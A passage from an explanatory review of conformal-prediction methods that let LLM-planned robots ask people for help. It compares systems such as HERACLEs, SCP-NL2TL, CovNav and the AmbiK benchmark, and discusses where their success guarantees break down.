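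S-ATLAS also has an optional feature that may weaken its guarantee. When a robot is unsure, the team can choose again in a different order and ask a person only if several orders fail. In one test, robot 1 couldn't decide whether to go to a water bottle or the closed fridge that contained it. When robot 2 chose first, its set contained only the fridge. Wang, He and Kantaros argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration tasks can also use varying orders. But calibration covers an order picked at random, whereas the team keeps an order because it produced small sets. This could favour orders in which the model is confidently wrong. The feature was off in the main experiments, so they don't show whether this happens.

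### Splitting a mission with formal logic

Long missions are also hard because the language model must keep track of which parts are done and which must come first. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this job to a conventional planning program. The system, HERACLEs, comes from the same group as S-ATLAS.

The user writes the mission in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U), but describes each sub-task in ordinary English. For example, a robot might have to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered an apple or a drink:

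◇pen ∧ (¬pen U (apple ∨ drink))

The planning program works out which sub-task can come next, and the language model chooses the actions for it. If the prediction set has more than one action, the robot first requests a different sub-task from the program. It asks a person for help only if no other sub-task is available. For example, if it is unclear which drink to deliver, the robot can deliver the apple instead.

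Wang, Tong and colleagues compared HERACLEs with KnowNo on 111 missions, giving KnowNo an English translation of each formula. At a 90% target, HERACLEs asked for help in 9% of decisions with Llama 2-13b, against 81% for KnowNo. With Llama 3-8b the rates were 20% and 67%. HERACLEs met the target with both models.

A smaller test suggests that splitting the mission accounts for most of this gain. The robot had to deliver four objects in any order. When the formula listed four separate deliveries, the help rate was 10%. Combining two, three and then all four deliveries into one sub-task raised it to 35%, 50% and 85%. In the last case the planning program has nothing to split, and HERACLEs works like KnowNo.

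A more accurate model doesn't always ask for help less often. Without help, Llama 3-8b planned 89.7% of the missions correctly and Llama 2-13b 81.3%, yet Llama 3-8b asked for help about twice as often, apparently because its probabilities were less useful for separating right actions from wrong ones.

The guarantee now covers the whole formula, provided that the planning program always finds a solution when one exists and the robot's movements work. Switching sub-tasks when a set is too large raises the same concern as reordering the robots. A more practical limit is that someone has to write the formula, and the guarantee doesn't protect the user if the formula misstates what they want.

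### Checking the formula before the robot uses it

Language models can translate instructions into formulas, but a wrong formula may look valid. ConformalNL2LTL, an earlier method, builds the formula through a series of calibrated questions and passes uncertain ones to a stronger model or the user. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, instead decide whether to accept a translator's finished formula, without changing the translator. They argue that a prediction set is of little use here because a planner needs one formula to execute.

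SCP-NL2TL combines two signs of trouble. A language model translates the formula back into English, and another judges how well the result matches the original instruction. The software also translates the instruction five times and checks how many of the formulas agree. It averages the two scores and accepts the formula if the result is below a calibrated threshold. The rule for setting that threshold is:

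(wrong formulas accepted in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration examples and α is the risk the user will tolerate. With 600 examples and α = 0.10, the threshold can let through at most 59 wrong formulas.

SCP-NL2TL replaces the coverage guarantee with a limit, α, on the share of all instructions for which it accepts a wrong formula. Rejected formulas count as harmless, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher than α. In one test, GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic, a related language with time limits, and about 48% of its formulas were wrong. At a 10% risk limit, SCP-NL2TL accepted 34.7% of the formulas. If errors reached that limit, 10 of every 34.7 accepted formulas, or about 29%, would be wrong. That is better than 48%, but a user who reads "10% risk" might expect fewer errors.

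The calibration worked as designed, keeping the average risk below the limit or within one standard error of it across 18 combinations of difficulty and risk limit. With a threshold calibrated for coverage, the risk exceeded the limit in 13 of the 18. For linear temporal logic, the language HERACLEs uses, GPT-5.2's error rate was 50% to 65%, and at a 10% risk limit the system rejected every formula.

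### Deciding when to look further or think longer

A robot can sometimes resolve its uncertainty without asking anyone. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) applied conformal prediction to robots that explore a building to answer a question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. The question comes with a fixed list of answers, usually four. Each time the robot stops to take a picture, a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, gives a probability for each answer. The robot keeps a set of possible answers and stops exploring when only one remains.

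The same model helps choose where to go. The software labels possible directions on the camera image with letters and asks the model which one is worth exploring. It stores the resulting probabilities on a map because the model has no memory of where the robot has been.

The multi-step guarantee still holds, but it now covers the answer to a question. The true answer stays in the set at the chosen rate, so a robot that stops with one answer left can give it with calibrated confidence. The guarantee is weaker if the robot runs out of time with two or more answers left, because it then has to guess, whereas KnowNo would let a person choose.

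*EfficientEQA* (2024) lets the model write its own answer instead of choosing from a fixed list, which allows a wider range of questions. The robot stops exploring when one camera image is an outlier among those it has taken, but this test doesn't limit how often the answer is wrong.

In *CovNav*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) use prediction sets to decide when a robot's language model should reason for longer. The robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed. When it sees a different object, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, judges whether the target is likely to be nearby. If the prediction set contains only "yes" or only "no", the robot uses that answer. Otherwise the same model reasons step by step before answering.

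The robot used slow reasoning for 12.4% of queries. In 100 episodes from HM3D v1, a collection of scanned buildings, it found the target 62.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% using only fast answers and 64.2% using only slow reasoning. The average time was 0.72 seconds, compared with 3.40 seconds using only slow reasoning.

The conformal guarantee contributes little to this result. Wu and colleagues set the allowed error rate to 0.5, so the prediction set has to contain the correct yes-or-no label only half the time, which random guessing would achieve. The guarantee also covers only these labels, not whether the robot finds the object. Its calibration pairs come from typical furnishings of four kinds of room, but the robot consults the small model mainly about less common objects.

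The method works much like an ordinary confidence threshold. Allowing more errors made the robot reason slowly more often, from 8.2% of queries at an error rate of 0.2 to 22.4% at 0.8. With only two labels, the extra slow reasoning must have come from empty sets, where neither answer passed the confidence threshold, rather than from sets that contained both. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did almost as well, with 60.9% success on HM3D v1 and slow reasoning for 10.1% of queries. Conformal prediction did give a reasonable threshold without trial and error, while a fixed threshold of 0.8 cut success to 54.2%.

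### Learning what to ask

All the robots that ask for help this way offer a person a list of actions. A list works well when there are two bowls to choose between, but badly in a house full of cups, where one question about colour could rule out most of them. The robot also has to identify the options before it can list them.

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to find the options and choose its own questions. In their simulated homes, a person asks for "the cup" but has a particular one in mind. The agent might find two red cups, a white one and two green ones in different places. It can ask whether the cup is green and then whether it is on the kitchen counter, and those two answers may be enough to identify it.

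They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. A language model with access to the simulator's hidden information worked out the useful sub-goals and the best sequences of questions, which determined the rewards. The agent learned when to search, when to ask and when to pick something up. Its success rate beat every baseline, including GPT-4o, by at least 40.3% in new homes and 19.1% on new kinds of ambiguity. When rewarded only for sub-goals, it performed close to random, so it seems to have needed direct feedback on its questions.

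The agent could ask only about an object's attributes, location or size, so its questions were less open than a person's. The simulated user answered only yes or no, and the simulator carried out every movement perfectly. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) presents a similar system that detects an ambiguous instruction, discusses it with the user over several turns, and then passes the clarified task to a separate model that controls the robot's movements.

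Neither approach offers a coverage guarantee, and training fixes the balance between asking and acting, so a user can't request 95% success. A developer could in principle add a guarantee to a trained agent by calibrating when it may stop asking. The developer would run the agent on labelled tasks and record the lowest probability it gave the intended object during each dialogue, much as KnowNo scores a sequence of steps. The agent would first need to give a probability for each candidate object, but the one Ramrakhya and colleagues trained outputs only its next action or question.

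## What the success guarantee assumes and where it breaks

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and that people answer the robot's questions correctly. If either assumption fails, the success rate can fall below the target the user set, such as 85%. Even a robot that meets its target can be unsafe, because the target is an average across tasks and the robot may fail more often on a dangerous group of them. If the language model's probabilities are uninformative, the robot can meet its target but ask for help too often.

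### When new tasks differ from the calibration set

Calibration works because a new task is just another draw from the same pool. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen and then sold to a family will face a different pool, and there is a simple limit on how much this can hurt:

coverage on new tasks ≥ (1 − ε) − TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration tasks and new tasks, which is the most that the probability of any event can differ between them. "The prediction set contains the correct action" is one such event, so its probability can't fall by more than TV. Suppose 90% of a family's tasks follow the calibration distribution and 10% are of a kind it never included. TV is then 0.1, so an 85% target still gives at least 75%.

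The bound is hard to use in practice. Estimating the distance between the calibration tasks and the new ones takes a large sample of new tasks, and anyone who had one could label it and recalibrate. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If every task in the new home involves an object that was absent from calibration, the distance is 1 and the bound drops to zero, even if the model handles the new objects well. Coverage depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct action, so the old cut-off still works if those probabilities have the same distribution as before.

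The few tests on unfamiliar tasks are fairly reassuring. Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo on 100 scenes with new objects and instructions, at a target of 85%. It succeeded in 80% of them with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, compared with 83% for both models on familiar kitchen scenes. A robot with a true success rate of 85% would succeed in 80 or fewer of 100 scenes about one time in ten, so the GPT-3.5 result is within sampling error. But 100 scenes are too few to rule out a real drop, since a 95% confidence interval around 80% runs from about 71% to 87%.

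Wang and colleagues tested CoFineLLM on a sharper change. They calibrated on grids containing keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested on smaller grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 scenarios, CoFineLLM's coverage was 98.1% against a target of 95%, and a model with ordinary fine-tuning reached 95.1%. But the new grids seem to have been easier, and a shift towards easier tasks poses little threat to the guarantee. CoFineLLM finished 71.7% of the new missions without help, compared with 49.8% in the original environment.

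Robots that follow directions through a building are a harder test. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) calibrated four navigation models in buildings they had seen in training and tested them in new ones. Their method takes one score from each route, much as KnowNo does for a multi-step task. At each step it divides the score of the correct action by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the model's highest probability for any action, and keeps the largest result on the route. The division lets more actions into the prediction set when the model is unsure.

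When routes were drawn from one pool of buildings, the rate at which the sets contained every correct action on a route was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. In new buildings, whole-route coverage missed its target in all but one of the six combinations of model and dataset. Coverage of individual steps was much better. At a 90% target, one model's sets contained the correct action in 96.5% of steps, compared with 85.4% when the researchers calibrated on individual steps. But six independent steps at 96.5% give a fully covered route only 81% of the time, and calibrating on whole routes increased the average set size from 2.6 actions to 6.7. Whole-route calibration accounts for the dependence between steps, but not for the differences between new buildings and those used for calibration.

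Other repairs address the shift directly. If a home has twice the share of microwave tasks that the calibration set had, the software can give each microwave example twice the weight when it sets the cut-off. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the new tasks differ only in how often each kind occurs. Reweighting can't help with a kind of task that has no calibration examples.

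For language models, the weights themselves are a problem. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue that similar wording is often a shallow guide to whether a model will be reliable. They instead propose a score that measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer at each of its internal layers. In their question-answering tests, the gains were clearest when calibration and test questions came from different subjects. The score requires access to the model's internal layers, and they don't claim that it restores the formal guarantee under a shift.

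In 2023, Ren and colleagues suggested collecting calibration examples in the home where the robot will work, with the residents saying what they meant. This may be the most practical remedy, but someone would have to repeat it when the household or its habits changed.

### When an average is not enough

An 85% success rate can hide a group of tasks that nearly always fail. If the prediction set contains the correct action in 94% of cases for nine tenths of tasks, and in 4% of cases for the rest, average coverage is still 85%:

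0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 4% = 85%

If the neglected tenth were the tasks that use the oven, the guarantee would be true and of little comfort.

Liang and colleagues' separate tests gave less extreme results. With GPT-4, KnowNo succeeded on 95% of clear instructions, 93.5% of ambiguous ones and 83% of safety-critical ones. The share of its prediction sets that included an option that could be unsafe varied far more, from 7% on the mixed safety benchmark to 64% on the safety-critical tasks. If a person picks the safe option from such a set, the task counts as a success, so the success rate doesn't measure this danger. On the safety-critical tasks, introspective planning without a conformal cut-off succeeded 93% of the time, and 6% of its sets included an unsafe option.

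No method can guarantee 85% success for every individual scene without stronger assumptions about the data, but a developer can calibrate separately for each group of tasks that matters. Microwave tasks would then have their own cut-off and perhaps a stricter target. The robot must be able to identify a task's group before it acts. This is easy for tasks that use the microwave, but ambiguous tasks can't be calibrated as their own group because ambiguity is what the robot is using the method to detect.

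Splitting the data also makes each cut-off less reliable. With 400 calibration examples and an 85% target, true coverage varies between possible calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Splitting those examples into ten groups of 40 raises the standard deviation to about 5.5 points for each group. Labelling more examples would reduce this variation, and is probably worth the effort for the few tasks that could start a fire.

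### When the probabilities are biased or hidden

KnowNo's success guarantee holds even when the language model's probabilities are poor, but the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, the help rate rose to 86% while the success rate stayed on target. A developer could reduce this bias by asking each question several times with the letters in different orders and averaging the results, but this would require more calls to the model.

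A harder problem arises when a commercial model returns only text, without token likelihoods. The software can then send the same question many times and count the answers. If twenty queries about what to do with the bowl return the plastic bowl 11 times, the metal bowl 8 times and the recycling bin once, the frequencies 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 can replace the letter probabilities, and calibration works as before. Twenty samples give a coarse measure with many ties, so LofreeCP, which Su and colleagues introduced in *API Is Enough* (2024), also uses how widely the answers are spread and how close they are in meaning.

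Sampling puts a ceiling on the target, as KnowNo's polling baseline showed, because the correct answer sometimes never appears among the samples. Wang and colleagues, whose layer-based score also relies on sampled answers, give the lowest failure rate that such a method can promise:

lowest ε = (calibration questions with no correct answer among the samples) / (N + 1)

If 80 of 400 calibration questions have no correct sample, the error rate can't be set below 80/401, or about 20%, so a user can't ask for 85% success. KnowNo itself avoids this limit by including "an option not listed here" among the choices.

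### A harder kitchen benchmark

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to apply LofreeCP to robot tasks, as part of a wider comparison. The researchers created AmbiK because KnowNo's test tasks were short and simple, with three or four objects in a scene. AmbiK's kitchens contain about 23 objects on average, and its plans have about seven steps. Language models drafted the tasks, and three people checked them.

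The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the clear version tells the robot to fill the glass food storage container with honey, and the ambiguous version omits "glass" even though there is also a plastic container. In 42% of pairs, like this one, the missing detail is a matter of preference and the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, the robot should use common sense, because people don't expect it to ask questions such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. The other 15.5% involve safety, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate, and the robot should normally work out the answer itself.

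Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP with a target of 80%, using 100 examples for calibration and 800 for testing. They also tried a plain prompt that asks the model to name its best action and label it "certain" or "uncertain". The main models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all long superseded. The table shows results for two of them. "Intent matched" is the share of keywords from the intended action, such as "glass", that appeared in the robot's options.

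| Method and model | Help rate, clear | Help rate, preference | Intent matched, clear | Intent matched, preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 29% | 13% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 44% | 29% |
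| Certain/uncertain prompt, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 33% |
| Certain/uncertain prompt, Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 62% |

None of the methods worked for deciding when the robot should ask for help. With many of them, the robot never asked or almost always asked, and with the rest it asked about as often on clear tasks as on ambiguous ones. The plain prompt usually matched the intended action best, though LofreeCP did better on ambiguous tasks with Llama-2-7B. But the plain prompt was a poor way to decide when to ask, because with it the robot never asked on AmbiK and asked 99% of the time on KnowNo's own kitchen tasks.

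In AmbiK, Ivanova and colleagues conclude that token likelihoods are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. That may well be right for these models, but some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. KnowNo's sets with GPT-4 never held more than one option, yet in 16% of task pairs the ambiguous task had a larger set than the clear one, which is possible only if the clear task's set was empty. AmbiK counts an empty set as not asking for help, whereas KnowNo asks for help unless the set holds exactly one option.

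The scores for intent are also odd. A baseline that takes the model's single best action and never asks for help scored zero everywhere, while the certain/uncertain prompt, which also produces a single action, scored 69% on clear tasks with GPT-4. The difference may come more from how the software scored each method's output than from the quality of the plans.

AmbiK doesn't refute the conformal guarantee, because its keyword matching doesn't measure coverage. If none of the four proposed actions is right, KnowNo's correct choice is "an option not listed here", which contains no keywords. On KnowNo's original kitchen tasks, Ivanova and colleagues measured 79% success with GPT-3.5, close to the 80% target. Their results are better evidence that a method can look sound on short tasks and become almost useless on longer ones with more objects. Scores from older models don't show how a 2026 model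 would do on AmbiK.

### When people make mistakes or tire of questions

KnowNo's proof treats the person as infallible, but real people mishear, hurry and change their minds, and each wrong answer can turn a success into a failure. If the robot asks in 67% of decisions and people answer 5% of its questions wrongly, an 85% guarantee falls to about 82%:

0.85 − 0.67 × 0.05 ≈ 0.82

The same rate of human error does more damage over a long task. In the food-sorting trials, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of tasks and in 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times per three-step task. If people answered 5% of those questions wrongly, success could fall from the 75% target to about 66%. For single decisions, the guarantee can be corrected by subtracting the error rate from the target. With a 90% target and a 5% error rate, success would be at least 85% even if the robot asked every time. This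 correction assumes that the error rate is known and doesn't rise as the robot asks more questions.

A person who has to answer a question for two out of three requests may start picking the first option just to get the job done. Ivanova and colleagues cite research which found that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time, which is far more often than people are used to, although its instructions were deliberately awkward.

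Minimising the average number of options, as KnowNo does, doesn't directly limit these interruptions. One alternative is to let the robot tolerate some uncertainty. Feliren and colleagues simulated a navigation robot that asks only when its prediction set exceeds a chosen size:

| When the robot asks | Steps with help | Routes completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
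| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The last step in the table more than doubles the number of questions but raises the success rate by less than eight percentage points. An operator might reasonably stop at 32%, but that gives up the guarantee, because the robot then acts without help on sets that contain several actions. The helper in this test was a simulator that knew the whole route and never made a mistake.

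A limit on set size still treats every question as equally costly and every error as equally bad. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe an older approach called adjustable autonomy, in which a system hands a decision to a person only when the expected improvement outweighs the cost and delay. In a simple form, the robot asks if:

(q − p) × L > c

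Here q is the chance that the person chooses correctly, p is the chance that the robot does, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the time or attention that asking takes. Suppose q is 0.95, p is 0.56 and a question takes 30 seconds of someone's attention. If a mistake means spending a minute moving an apple from one bin to another, asking saves about 23 seconds on average, which is less than the 30 it takes, so it isn't worth it. If a mistake could wreck a microwave, asking is clearly worth it. KnowNo applies the same cut-off in both cases.

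This rule needs an accurate value of p for each decision, which conformal prediction doesn't provide. Someone would also have to judge how bad a ruined microwave is compared with an interrupted dinner. With both, the robot could save its questions for the decisions where they help most.

### Why a calibrated threshold is still useful

For some errors, a robot can do better than a statistical guarantee. Samani and Atkeson give the example of a block-stacking task in which GPT-4 produced a valid plan for only 40 of 100 problems. A conventional program checked every plan against the rules, so the robot carried out only valid ones, however often the model was wrong. When GPT-4 checked the plans instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A kitchen robot could use a similar program to block any plan that puts metal in the microwave.

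No such program can check which of two safe bowls a person means, because the instruction doesn't say and the robot can't find out by inspecting the kitchen. Samani and Atkeson present KnowNo's calibrated threshold as a way to limit the risk here. The limit holds only under the conditions above, but a robot that can't verify what a person wants has few other ways to limit that risk.
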